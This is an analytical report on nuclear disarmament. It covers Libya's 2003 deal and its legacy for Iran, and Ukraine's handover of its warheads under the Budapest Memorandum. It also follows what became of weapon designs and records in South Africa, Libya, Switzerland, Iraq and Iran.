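On the day of the announcement, President George W. Bush said Libya's "good faith will be returned". He gave no details, and a senior official said the two sides had not specifically discussed lifting sanctions or any other benefit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Vows to Dismantle WMD Program*. But Libya already knew that its weapons were one of the main obstacles to normal relations with Washington, so nobody needed to state the offer explicitly. The rewards came in stages, as Libya did what it had promised.

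| Date | What Libya had done | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | Let the first shipments go to Oak Ridge | End of US restrictions on travel to Libya |
| April 2004 | Shipped out the remaining centrifuge equipment and signed the additional protocol | End of a US law's threat to punish foreign firms that invested in Libyan oil |
| June 2004 | Submitted its first declaration under the protocol | Direct diplomatic relations with the United States |
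| September–October 2004 | Satisfied the United States that verification was "essentially complete" | End of the US trade embargo and of EU sanctions |
| June 2006 | Continued to cooperate | Removal from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism |

Most of these benefits cost other governments very little. The United States released $1.3 billion in frozen assets, and by 2006 the State Department's disarmament fund had committed about $34 million to Libya, including about $25 million for destroying chemical weapons and $2.5 million for retraining scientists. Libya gained most from trade and foreign investment, especially in oil.

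Libya got no security guarantee in return. In April 2004 the president of the Security Council, speaking for its members, expressed the hope that Libya's steps would improve the country's security, but the statement committed nobody to anything. In an interview that November, Gaddafi complained that Libya had received no security guarantees and too little help in converting its military programs to civilian use. He added that other countries would not follow Libya's example if it went unrewarded.

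### What decided it

American officials attributed Libya's disarmament to pressure. Libya made its approach just before the invasion of Iraq, and in April 2003 John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, said Iraq's fate should signal that the cost of pursuing such weapons was "potentially quite high". Officials also pointed to the seizure on the BBC China, which may have persuaded Libya that it would struggle to buy more.

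Jack Straw, Britain's foreign secretary, credited "painstaking diplomacy" over six or seven years. The Congressional Research Service cites two accounts of earlier Libyan offers to give up the programs, from 1992 and 1999, which the Iraq war cannot explain. The talks had been going for seven months before the seizure, so it cannot have started them.

But the early offers are weaker evidence than they look. Libya revived its centrifuge program in 1995, between the two offers, and bought parts much faster after the UN suspended its sanctions in 1999. It was still ordering them while its envoys were negotiating in 2003. Gaddafi seems to have wanted both normal relations and a bomb. The American sanctions that remained after Libya settled Lockerbie forced him to choose between them.

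Libya also lost little by giving up the program. The country had spent money on it for two decades without producing any enriched uranium, and the prime minister said that the weapons programs would have had only limited military and political use. Gaddafi reportedly asked the Libyan People's National Congress who the enemy was supposed to be. Some observers also said that he feared al-Qaeda and wanted Western help against it. Most plausibly, sanctions and the failing program made Gaddafi willing to deal, and the Iraq war and the interception of the BBC China affected when he did so and perhaps how much he disclosed. No one can tell from the evidence how much each factor contributed, and most people who have tried were defending a policy.

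### 2011

In 2011 an uprising against Gaddafi became a civil war. The Security Council authorised the use of force to protect civilians, and NATO bombed his forces for seven months. The campaign drifted towards removing him, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three lessons from Libya for the war in Iran*, and the governments taking part never agreed whether that was the aim. Rebels captured and killed him in October. Power then split among militias and weak interim governments. In late 2013 the IAEA was still arranging to check some 6,400 barrels of uranium concentrate, which a Libyan army battalion was guarding.

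The intervention did not break any security promise that Britain and the United States are known to have made in 2003. But American officials had presented Libya as a safe example to follow. In 2004 Bolton called it a "powerful precedent that a state can surrender WMD without a regime change", and Bush said he hoped other nations would do the same. Neither statement was a guarantee, but any government considering the same choice could reasonably have been reassured by them until 2011.

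It is much less clear that keeping the program would have saved Gaddafi. He had no bomb. His engineers had been failing to build one for twenty years, and they would have had to succeed in the next eight to have one by 2011. A ready-made plant from Khan might have made that possible, but Western intelligence had already found his supply line.

### What people now mean by the "Libya model"

In 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry reportedly said that Libya's disarmament had been "used as an invasion tactic to disarm the country". The Zambian Observer's *GADDAFI DID EVERYTHING AMERICA ASKED*, a polemical post from the 2026 war with Iran, quotes this statement to explain why Iran would never hand over its uranium. The post also exaggerates the story, saying that Gaddafi gave up "his nukes", which he never had, and that he had written security guarantees, which contradicts what he himself said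 in 2004.

Israeli and American leaders cite Libya as a model for a deal with Iran. In April 2025 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said he would accept only a "Libyan-style" deal, in which the Americans would blow up Iran's installations and dismantle its equipment. Donald Trump also said that a full diplomatic solution, "the way it was done in Libya", would be a good thing (JNS, in *Netanyahu: Iran deal must entail blowing up, dismantling nuclear sites*). But most of Libya's equipment left the country in crates, with Libya's consent, and blowing up buildings is closer to what the IAEA did in Iraq.

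In Tehran the same word refers to 2011. The United States attacked Iran in June 2025, and the following January Foad Izadi, a political scientist at the University of Tehran, told Sputnik Arabic (2026), a Russian state outlet, that Washington and Israel wanted to repeat "the Libyan experience". He meant an attack to bring down the government on the pretext of human rights. The war that began on 28 February 2026 killed Iran's longtime leader, and by March the Atlantic Council's article described "another Libya" as a familiar way to ask whether Iran would collapse.

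Netanyahu kept asking for essentially the same terms as the 2003 deal, often without naming it. Two weeks before the war, he said Iran must lose its enrichment equipment and its enriched uranium must leave the country, according to Republic World's *US Deal With Iran Must Dismantle Nuclear Infrastructure* (2026). In May, the Greek news site enikos.gr reported that Iran's new supreme leader had ordered officials to block any export of the near-weapons-grade uranium, and linked the refusal to Gaddafi's fate. In June, American and Iranian negotiators were discussing a 15-year ban on enrichment, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Libyan site Alwasat, while Iran still publicly insisted on its right to enrich.

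Even if Iran accepted Libya's terms, inspectors could not verify compliance the way they did in Libya. Iran has enriched its own uranium for years, so a shipment abroad would show how much had left the country but not how much Iran had made. To find that out, inspectors would have to compare the uranium that went into Iran's enrichment plants with what came out, as they did in South Africa.

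## What did Ukraine hold, and what was it promised?

Libya gave up its program without any promise of protection, but Ukraine spent more than two years asking for one. In December 1994 the United States, Russia and Britain signed assurances about Ukraine's security. Ukraine, for its part, sent about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads to Russia. Twenty years later Russia seized Crimea, and in 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion. Many Ukrainians now think their country gave up its best defence for a piece of paper. Whether they are right depends on what Ukraine could have done with the weapons and on what the assurances said.

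### The arsenal

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, its strategic (long-range) nuclear weapons were in four new states: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine's share, which the Soviet Union had built to hit the United States, was the third-largest arsenal in the world. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), by an American diplomat who helped negotiate the weapons' removal, lists 176 intercontinental missiles in underground silos. Of these, 130 were SS-19s with six warheads each and 46 were newer SS-24s with ten each, a total of 1,240 warheads. Ukraine also had 44 heavy bombers and several hundred warheads for their cruise missiles. In all, it had about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined.

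Ukraine also had about 2,500 tactical weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield. In December 1991 the former Soviet republics agreed to move these to Russia by the following July. Leonid Kravchuk, Ukraine's president, halted the transfers in March 1992 because he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling the weapons, but he let the transfers resume within a month. On a visit to Washington in May he told reporters that about half the weapons had gone. The next day he said that all had gone except those of the Black Sea Fleet, whose ownership Russia and Ukraine disputed. Pifer does not know whether Kravchuk's defence ministry had failed to inform him or Russia had moved the weapons without telling Ukraine. Either way, Kyiv resolved to have more say over the strategic weapons.

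### Possession without control

In 1992 most of the Soviet rocket troops in Ukraine joined the new Ukrainian armed forces. Ukrainians maintained the missiles and manned the launch posts but could not fire a missile on Kyiv's orders. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, had handed the launch codes to Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, on 25 December 1991. Only Yeltsin had the "nuclear briefcase", which activated the central launch system when its holder used a key and a six-digit code.

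Kravchuk wanted at least to be able to stop a launch from Ukrainian soil. According to *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a set of commentaries on the historian Mariana Budjeryn's book about the episode, with her reply, he asked Ukrainian specialists for a "blocking button", which proved infeasible. He then agreed a spoken code with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine. Without that code, Mikhtyuk was to ignore any launch order from Moscow. Kravchuk's veto therefore depended entirely on one general's loyalty, and he had no way to order a launch himself.

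Ukraine had more control over the warheads in storage. American officials had assumed that Russian soldiers guarded the bunkers holding the spare missile warheads and the cruise missile warheads, but in autumn 1993 Ukrainian officials told them that the guards were all Ukrainian. Russian officers later confirmed this to Pifer and said they had trusted the Ukrainians because they had served together in the Soviet forces. But the Russians had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads. Budjeryn wrote in her book that Moscow controlled the three main storage sites, but she corrected this after reading a Ukrainian missile commander's memoir. Ukraine therefore guarded weapons that only another government could use, much as a country may host an AI model that a foreign company controls remotely.

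### What keeping the weapons would have taken

Soon after independence, senior officers of the missile army spent a day with foreign and defence ministry officials discussing what an independent nuclear force would need. The table combines the points they raised, as Pifer reports them, with Budjeryn's account of Ukraine's industry.

| Need | What Ukraine had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to fire | Crews and launch posts | Its own system for ordering a launch |
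| Missiles | The factory that built the SS-24 | Plants for servicing the SS-19, which were in Russia |
| Warhead upkeep | Storage sites and guards | A source of tritium, a test site and Soviet test data |
| New warheads | Uranium mines | Enrichment, plutonium separation and a warhead plant |
| Money | A shrinking economy | Billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions |

Ukraine could probably have gained the ability to launch. In *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Giacomo 2022), Budjeryn said that Ukraine could technically have established control over the weapons "with some effort". Keeping them working would have been harder. The warheads had a service life of 10 to 15 years, and many of the warheads and missiles would have expired by the late 1990s. The warheads also used tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion. Half of it decays about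 every twelve years, so it has to be replaced. If Ukraine had broken the Russian locks in 1993 and done nothing else, it would have had a few years of uncertain deterrence and then a dangerous collection of old warheads.

It is less certain how fast Ukraine could have filled these gaps. *Budapest Memorandum at 25* (Budjeryn and Bunn 2020), a summary of a Harvard conference, judges that Ukraine had the scientific and technical capacity to build the missing parts in a relatively short time. Budjeryn says elsewhere that it had the know-how but not the budget. Both can be true, since scientists cannot build an enrichment plant without money. Ukraine only got as far as a feasibility study for such a plant.

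Budjeryn adds that the weapons were badly suited to deterring Russia, because the intercontinental missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more and could credibly threaten few Russian targets except perhaps Vladivostok. But the bombers and their cruise missiles could have struck nearer targets. Ukrainians guarded the cruise missile warheads, though they would have had to replace the firing devices to use them.

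The officials concluded that a nuclear force would be a daunting technical burden, would damage relations with the West, and might not help Ukraine much in its political disputes with Moscow. The government never published the review. Pifer suspects that the government did not want to weaken its bargaining position. That makes sense, because the United States and Russia would have offered less for an arsenal that Ukraine had admitted it could not maintain.

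### The bargain

Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, declared in July 1990, before independence, that the country would be free of nuclear weapons. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear and against Moscow, which had built the reactor and then lied about the accident. The declaration's drafters also thought Ukraine could not become independent while the Soviet nuclear forces on its territory took orders straight from Moscow.

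In May 1992 Ukraine, Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed the Lisbon Protocol with the United States. The protocol made the four former Soviet states parties to START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty to cut strategic weapons. It also committed Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time". In a letter to President George H. W. Bush, Kravchuk promised to eliminate every nuclear weapon in Ukraine within seven years. A Ukrainian official later told Pifer that after Lisbon only the terms remained to be settled.

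Settling the terms took another twenty months, mainly because of a dispute over who owned the weapons. Members of the Rada argued that Ukraine, as one of the Soviet Union's successors, owned those on its soil. Some wanted Ukraine to have a temporary nuclear status until it had dismantled them. Russia replied that the NPT had no such category, and that a state which owned nuclear weapons could not join as a non-nuclear member. American officials avoided the argument but insisted that Ukraine had a right to the commercial value of the uranium in the warheads. Budjeryn says this mattered to Ukrainians for more than the money, because being paid meant others recognised that the warheads were Ukraine's to give up.

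Ukraine and Russia announced a settlement at Massandra, in Crimea, in September 1993, but it collapsed almost at once. Kravchuk's critics at home said he had given up too much, and the two governments disputed whether Ukraine had agreed to hand over "all" its weapons or whether a Ukrainian adviser had deleted the word. In November the Rada ratified START I with so many conditions that Washington and Moscow both rejected the ratification. By the Rada's reading, Ukraine had to give up only 36 percent of the launchers and 42 percent of the warheads. Pifer has wondered whether the president and the Rada were playing good cop and bad cop. He asked a former senior Ukrainian official about this in 2019, but the official avoided answering.

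After Massandra the United States began to broker a deal itself. On 14 January 1994 Kravchuk, Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Its terms were these:

- Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads to Russia for dismantling.
- Russia would pay for the highly enriched uranium in them with fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations.
- The United States would give Ukraine at least $175 million towards destroying missiles, silos and bombers. The money came from the Nunn-Lugar program, which Congress had set up in 1991 to help dismantle Soviet weapons.
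- The United States, Russia and Britain would give Ukraine security assurances once it joined the NPT and START I took effect.

The payment in fuel worked because weapons uranium, unlike plutonium, had a legal market. Mixing one kilogram of uranium at 90 percent U-235 with about 26 kilograms of natural uranium makes roughly 27 kilograms of reactor fuel at 4 percent. Russia would deduct the cost of this conversion. In the first exchange, due within ten months, Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads. Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to start, so the United States paid it $60 million in advance under the 1993 deal to buy diluted Russian weapons uranium.

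The presidents recorded two other promises in private letters. Kravchuk promised to send the last warhead out of Ukraine by 1 June 1996, a date he did not want the Rada to see. Yeltsin promised to compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the tactical weapons that had already left. Russia wanted this kept secret because other former republics might have asked for the same. It later agreed to write off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukraine's energy debts. Both presidents nearly backed out, and Clinton had to persuade Kravchuk in Kyiv on 12 January and Yeltsin in Moscow the following evening. In February the Rada ratified START I again, by 260 votes to 3, without its earlier conditions.

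### Counting the warheads out

Russian and Ukrainian officials agreed between themselves how many warheads would leave each month and how much fuel would arrive in return, so if either side stopped, the other could stop too. The first 60 warheads went to Russia in March 1994. Ukraine complained at first that the fuel was arriving slowly, and in May 1996 a disagreement over the debt write-off nearly stopped the last shipments. The final two trains left on 31 May, a day before the deadline. Ukraine destroyed its last missile silo in October 2001.

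Inspectors in South Africa had to reconstruct the country's production history, but this was unnecessary in Ukraine because it had never made warheads. The Russian military had run the Soviet storage sites until 1992, so it presumably had records of what was there, and it badly wanted every warhead back. If Ukraine had kept any, Russia would have been the first to complain.

Ukraine worried that Russia would put the warheads back into service. In 1992 it had asked for international supervision of the tactical weapons' dismantling, but it settled for sending its own observers. Russia agreed to let Ukraine observe the dismantling of the strategic warheads too, which the Russian military regarded as almost unprecedented. Russian experts did not want to discuss the process in front of Americans, so Washington relied largely on what the two governments told it. The Clinton administration declared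 that no strategic warheads remained in Ukraine as of 1 June 1996, in a White House fact sheet reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994).

There is good reason to believe that Ukraine gave up all its warheads, though the evidence differs from South Africa's. Russia checked that Ukraine had handed over every warhead, and Ukrainian observers watched what Russia did with them. The two governments distrusted each other, so an account they agreed on is stronger evidence than one from either alone. Missiles, silos and bombers were easier to verify because START I already had rules for counting them. By April 1996 the United States had set aside almost $400 million for Ukraine, mostly to destroy strategic weapons and the installations that supported them.

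### An assurance, not a guarantee

Ukraine wanted a treaty that would oblige other countries to act if anyone attacked it. The Americans refused from the start. James Baker, Bush's secretary of state, worried that every other former Soviet republic would ask for the same, and neither Bush nor Clinton wanted a treaty that the Senate would have to approve. James Timbie, a State Department adviser, suggested collecting promises that the United States had already made to everyone in a document addressed to Ukraine.

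American officials were careful to say "assurances", because "guarantees" suggested the kind of commitment the United States had made to its NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both, so before the Trilateral Statement was signed, the American delegation read into the record that "guarantee" in the Ukrainian and Russian versions meant "assurance" in the English sense. The Ukrainian and Russian delegations confirmed this.

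The assurances took their final form in the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, the day Ukraine joined the NPT. Clinton, Yeltsin, the British prime minister John Major and Kravchuk's successor, Leonid Kuchma, signed it. In the text, which Pifer reprints, the United States, Russia and Britain reaffirmed their commitment "to respect the independence and sovereignty and the existing borders of Ukraine", and promised not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state.

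Only two clauses cover what the signatories would do if someone else broke the promises, and both are weak. The three powers would "seek immediate United Nations Security Council action" to help Ukraine only if it faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used", and Russia could veto any such action. In all other cases the signatories would "consult". They did not promise to send troops or weapons, or to punish an aggressor.

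According to Budjeryn, the consultation clause was the only new element in the memorandum. The rest came from the UN Charter, the 1975 Helsinki accords on European security and existing promises to NPT members. Ukraine's negotiators knew this was less than they had asked for. One of them, Borys Tarasyuk, recalled that it soon became obvious that neither Washington nor Moscow would accept a legally binding text. Even so, Ukraine published the memorandum in a collection of its international treaties.

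### 2014 and 2022

In early 2014, after protests toppled Ukraine's Russian-backed president, Russian troops seized Crimea and Russia annexed it. Russia called the change of government a CIA-backed coup and cited national security to justify its actions. It then stirred up a war in Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, which had killed about 13,000 people by early 2020.

Ukraine invoked the consultation clause. Ukraine, the United States and Britain met in Paris on 5 March 2014 without Russia, although its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in the city. The American and British foreign ministers issued a statement supporting Ukraine. Later that month Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea, and the General Assembly adopted one affirming Ukraine's territorial integrity. In February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

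Russia broke its promises. Budjeryn and Bunn consider that the United States and Britain fulfilled the letter of the memorandum, since it required them only to consult. Pifer thinks this judgment is too lenient on the United States. He says American officials told the Ukrainians during the negotiations that the United States would take an interest if Russia broke its word. He and Tarasyuk believe that Western governments should have done more, before and after 2014. Budjeryn also faults these governments for never describing the weapons they later sent Ukraine as a consequence of the memorandum. She argues that doing so would have given other states considering disarmament some reason to think such a promise was worth having.

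### Would the weapons have deterred Russia?

The best-known case for Ukraine keeping its nuclear weapons appeared in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in 1993. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that only nuclear weapons would reliably deter Russia, because Ukraine's conventional forces could not hold off a nuclear-armed Russia and no other country would give Ukraine a meaningful guarantee. His view of the guarantees has held up well, but he was wrong to think Ukraine was unlikely to hand its weapons to Russia, the state it feared most.

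Pifer does not claim that anyone in the negotiations foresaw Russia's invasions of 2014 or 2022, and he writes that the outcome could well have been different if Kyiv had seriously expected an invasion. But Budjeryn found no widespread fear of a major Russian attack in the early 1990s, and the most outspoken supporter of keeping the weapons seemed more concerned with deterring the United States. Ukraine therefore had to decide whether keeping an arsenal it could not maintain was worth losing Western aid, loans and military cooperation. Pifer thinks it clearly was not.

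The problem with Mearsheimer's argument is the time between Ukraine inheriting the weapons and being able to use them. To deter Russia in 2014, Ukraine would have had to take control of the arsenal in the early 1990s, with Russia watching, and then spend years and billions of dollars building the plants it lacked. Budjeryn and Bunn think that Russia would at least have tried to sabotage this and might have attacked, in which case Ukraine might not be an independent country today. That is speculation, but Polina Sinovets, a commentator on Budjeryn's book, cites an American intelligence report that when Ukraine halted transfers of tactical weapons in 1992, Russian officials threatened to destroy the remaining weapons where they were.

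Yurii Kostenko, who led the pro-nuclear group in the Rada, made the more modest argument that even weapons Ukraine could not fire made its territory safer. That may have been true for a few years, since nobody would lightly bomb a silo full of warheads. But the protection would have faded as the warheads aged, and Ukraine would have been isolated for as long as it kept them.

Nuclear weapons still affected the war. Sinovets points out that Russia's arsenal helped to keep American and other Western troops out of Ukraine. Other governments could reasonably conclude that nuclear weapons are useful to a state that already has them in working order. Ukraine never had a working arsenal of its own, and it is hard to see how it could have got one without help from Russia or at least tolerance from the West. It had a better chance of negotiating better terms, perhaps a written commitment to supply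 weapons if Russia broke its word. Even that is doubtful, because the Americans had ruled out new obligations before the bargaining began.

### What Ukraine has been offered since

The memorandum now shapes what Ukraine will accept to end the war. In December 2025, on its 31st anniversary, Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha said that Ukraine no longer trusted empty pledges but trusted "the strength of our army and weapons", according to Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty pledges anymore* (2025). A 28-point draft American peace plan that had appeared the month before would have required Ukraine to cede the rest of Donbas, halve its armed forces and accept limits on long-range weapons, in return for unspecified security arrangements. A revised version was milder but still did not say who would enforce the guarantees. Ukraine could not count on NATO membership either, because the alliance's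 32 members disagreed on admitting it immediately. France and Britain were leading a "Coalition of the Willing" to work out an alternative.

A year later the American offer had become somewhat firmer. On 19 November 2026, Jared Kushner, President Donald Trump's son-in-law and envoy, said in Berlin that Trump was willing to take security guarantees for Ukraine through Congress, according to TASS's *Trump ready to appeal to US Congress to ensure security guarantees*. That would depart from 1994, when American negotiators chose their words to avoid a Senate vote. The Moldovan broadcaster PRO TV Chișinău's *Trump ar putea oferi Ucrainei garanții de securitate* reported that Kushner wrote that the guarantees must be concrete and in writing, serve American interests, form part of a wider European security settlement and make another Russian invasion very unlikely. Zoria (2026), in *Washington now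 says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine*, noted that Kyiv had sought such a deal a year earlier and had still not seen any commitment on paper.

The main disagreement is over what would happen after an attack. American negotiators have ruled out stationing troops or setting up bases in Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelensky has asked which countries would come to its defence, what exactly they would do, and which troops would already be there. He also wants the guarantees to outlast Trump's presidency, ideally for good or at least several decades, according to a Kyiv Independent report relayed by the Lithuanian news site tv3.lt in *JAV atmetė galimybę*. A guarantee modelled on Article 5, NATO's promise of mutual defence, would not by itself oblige any country to use force.

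On 30 November, after talks in Kyiv with NATO's top commander in Europe, Zelensky said that the American and European sides had jointly confirmed specific options for security guarantees, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Security guarantees 'taking on more concrete form,' Zelensky says*. He was preparing to take them to Trump and Congress. Kushner has said that Russia is willing to discuss guarantees inspired by Article 5, but Moscow has repeatedly rejected the idea and has not publicly confirmed that it is willing.

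## What happened to the weapon designs and the know-how?

Ukraine had not designed the warheads it sent to Russia, so it had few secrets about them to surrender. South Africa and Libya had weapon designs. Inspectors there weighed uranium and counted machine parts, but they mostly had to take the government's word about the drawings, the software and the skills of the staff.

### What South Africa burned and what it missed

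*South Africa*, a briefing written during the 1993 visits, reports that the government said it had destroyed every part of the weapons program, including drawings and computer software, before any inspector saw it. The government had appointed an independent auditor, the physicist Wynand Mouton, but he mainly followed the HEU from the bombs back to the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), which Kelley (2020) thinks he did well. Nobody audited the destruction of the technical papers, which included research on two more advanced kinds of bomb. Officials had decided this research was not sensitive, since it had never led to a weapon.

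The engineers who carried out the destruction came from the Circle, Armscor's bomb plant, and concentrated on hardware. By Kelley's account, they paid little or no attention to computers and computer codes, and spent little time on the records of the AEC, whose scientists had designed the first device. South Africa's statement about software is therefore hard to rely on. Staff were still burning papers on the day de Klerk told parliament about the bombs.

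Staff rewrote a number of documents to remove the secrets but keep the knowledge that had commercial value. Advena, a newer Armscor laboratory built to develop a more compact bomb, printed a drawing from that research in a sales brochure for its milling machine, without explaining what the drawing showed. According to Harris's *South Africa Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy*, officials destroyed the nuclear papers in bulk along with other state records between 1990 and 1994, but there is evidence that some survived.

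People were even harder to account for. Half of Advena's staff lost their jobs in 1991, and the better-qualified ones looked for work wherever they could. A private company bought the Circle's technique for making centrifuge magnets. According to Kelley, somebody then marketed staff and equipment from the magnet project to Khan's network, which was already using former AEC staff to build uranium-handling equipment for Libya. When the IAEA looked into this in 2004, the remains of the centrifuge project were gone. All of South Africa's uranium was under safeguards by then, but some of the country's expertise had gone into Libya's weapons program.

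### The drawings in Libya

Libya told the IAEA that in late 2001 or early 2002 it had received documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. Western intelligence agencies had watched Libya's centrifuge purchases closely but did not know about the documents until Libya revealed them. According to *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008), the design, which Pakistan had acquired in the early 1980s, was for a Chinese warhead tested in 1966. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks Khan used such designs to persuade customers to buy his more expensive centrifuges. The Libyans described the drawings as a gift they had not asked for.

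Only two of the IAEA's inspectors, Kelley and a French colleague, had clearance to examine a bomb design, and they had one day with the drawings. Secrecy rules forbade them to say whether the drawings were accurate, so they reported that the parts were arranged in a way consistent with a nuclear weapon and that the agency could not judge whether the design would work. They then worked out which machine tools and explosives Libya would need to build it, and visited about 20 sites to look for them. This was sensible, because it is easier to find a furnace than to find out who has read a document. They found suitable furnaces in missile factories, but no sign that Libya had used them for a bomb.

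ElBaradei first wanted the drawings destroyed in Libya, but then agreed that they were evidence and should be kept. The agency had nowhere secure enough to store them, so the United States took custody. According to the Congressional Research Service, Libya claimed that it had never assessed the design because it had nobody competent to do so. This is plausible, since Libya could not get its centrifuges to work. One press report suggested that important parts of the design were missing. Kelley called the question of whether Libya handed over the only copies "impossible to answer".

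### The Tinner files

Prosecutors suspected the Swiss engineers Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco of helping to set up the Malaysian workshop that made Libya's centrifuge parts. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized their computers, which held more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files. The files included designs for smaller, more advanced nuclear weapons than the one in Libya's design. Albright feared that Khan's network had sold these designs to Iran or North Korea, since both needed a warhead small enough for their missiles.

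The designs seemed to come from Pakistan's own arsenal. Albright reports that Pakistani officials were shocked when the IAEA told them this. In public, Pakistan denied that any foreigner had ever had access to its designs, and Khan denied supplying them, as Swissinfo's *Pakistani nuclear expert denies supplying plans* reported.

Switzerland had no weapons experts and asked the IAEA for help in 2006. According to Deutsche Welle, the agency apparently told the Swiss that they could destroy the files or give them to one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. On 14 November 2007 the Swiss cabinet ordered the destruction of everything investigators had seized from the Tinner family, according to *Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence. IAEA staff supervised the destruction.

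The Swiss government said it destroyed the designs to keep them away from terrorists, but others suspected that it was hiding the family's work for the CIA. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* quotes a diplomat who said that a country able to protect billions in numbered bank accounts could "guard a few CDs". The destruction also deprived prosecutors of evidence they needed in a criminal case, and Khan claimed that the documents would have helped to prove his innocence.

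In December 2008, thirteen months after the cabinet's order, the federal prosecutor's office reported that it had found copies of some of the files in its archive. The GPDel traced them to a police report of May 2006, whose attachments included copies of documents seized from the Tinners. The material filled 39 folders. These were ordinary office copies that had stayed in the files, so their survival doesn't imply that anyone meant to keep the designs.

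The cabinet then let prosecutors use the remaining copies, after replacing the most sensitive passages with filler text. In 2013, once the verdicts were final, it had the copies destroyed, again under IAEA supervision, except for a few enrichment papers that the agency wanted, according to Swissinfo. Switzerland had missed 39 folders the first time, even though it wanted the designs gone, knew where they had come from and held them in its own offices.

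Crail relates that the design reportedly also turned up outside Switzerland, on computers linked to Khan's network in Bangkok and several other cities. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received it. In a September 2008 report quoted by The Independent, the IAEA said that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination". Investigators could not determine how many other copies existed, or whether Iran or North Korea had received the advanced design.

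### Iraq's missing records and Iran's hidden ones

Destroying records can also make it impossible to prove that the weapons are gone. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. Iraq declared some of them, but that summer it secretly destroyed much of the rest, along with many of the records.

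When Iraq later admitted this, it could not show how much it had destroyed. Missiles left wreckage with identifiable parts, and UN inspectors eventually accounted for all but two of the 819 that Iraq had imported from the Soviet Union. Biological agents were much harder to trace. Iraq said it had produced about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it in 1991, but Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Security Council in January 2003 that he had seen no convincing evidence of its destruction. The United States and Britain used such gaps to argue for the invasion that March. The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991 and had apparently destroyed its biological weapons by 1992.

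Inspectors understood Iraq's nuclear program better because more of its paperwork survived. In September 1991 they raided two office buildings and smuggled out two progress reports on the bomb. Iraq released many more papers in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons work, defected to Jordan. In early 2003, with an invasion likely, Baghdad trading companies let inspectors copy their computers' hard drives. Kelley says the team made two exact copies of each drive, gave one to Iraq under seal, and calculated a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single bit. Inspectors could use the fingerprint to check that a copy was exact, but not to tell whether anyone had made other copies.

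The drives showed that imports described in the press as nuclear were for ordinary rockets and loudspeakers. The Survey Group later confirmed the inspectors' finding that Iraq had no nuclear program in 2002–2003. Kelley writes that before the war, American officials kept pressing the inspectors to say that some issues were unsettled. When records are missing, a government that wants to keep a case open can always point to something that inspectors have not explained.

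Some of Iraq's bomb research also became public after the United States invaded the country over its weapons. A US Army team put captured documents on a public website, mistakenly including parts of an Iraqi declaration that contained information on bomb design. IAEA inspectors noticed and asked the United States to take them down. It is unclear how many people had copied them by then.

Iran kept its records. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, with some work continuing later. The agency's board then closed the matter as part of that year's nuclear deal. Iran has always denied seeking a bomb. In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran and took part of an archive from the earlier effort. Netanyahu displayed the material that April and said it included 55,000 pages and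 183 CDs. Iran called the documents fakes.

Most of the papers dated from before 2004, so they showed what Iran had learned but did not prove that it was building a bomb in 2018. They still mattered because the IAEA had closed the question without seeing them. Inspectors, reportedly helped by leads from the archive, later found uranium particles at sites that Iran had not declared. In May 2025 the agency judged that three of these sites were part of an undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran kept the knowledge after losing the papers, because it still had its scientists and may have had other copies.

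A disarming state's records can therefore help someone rebuild the weapons, but they are also some of the best evidence of what the state made and destroyed. South Africa partly avoided this problem by burning most of its drawings but keeping the log books that inspectors later matched to surviving parts.

### Why surviving designs did not undo disarmament

Libya had a bomb design but no fissile material to use it with. South Africa had the material, but it was under safeguards, so inspectors could accept some doubt about the design documents.

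Some of the supposedly secret information was already public. The chief engineer of South Africa's bomb plant kept referring to a secret book that had guided much of the planning. When he took it out of the safe, Kelley recognised it as the Smyth report, the official history of the American bomb project, which the US government had published in August 1945.

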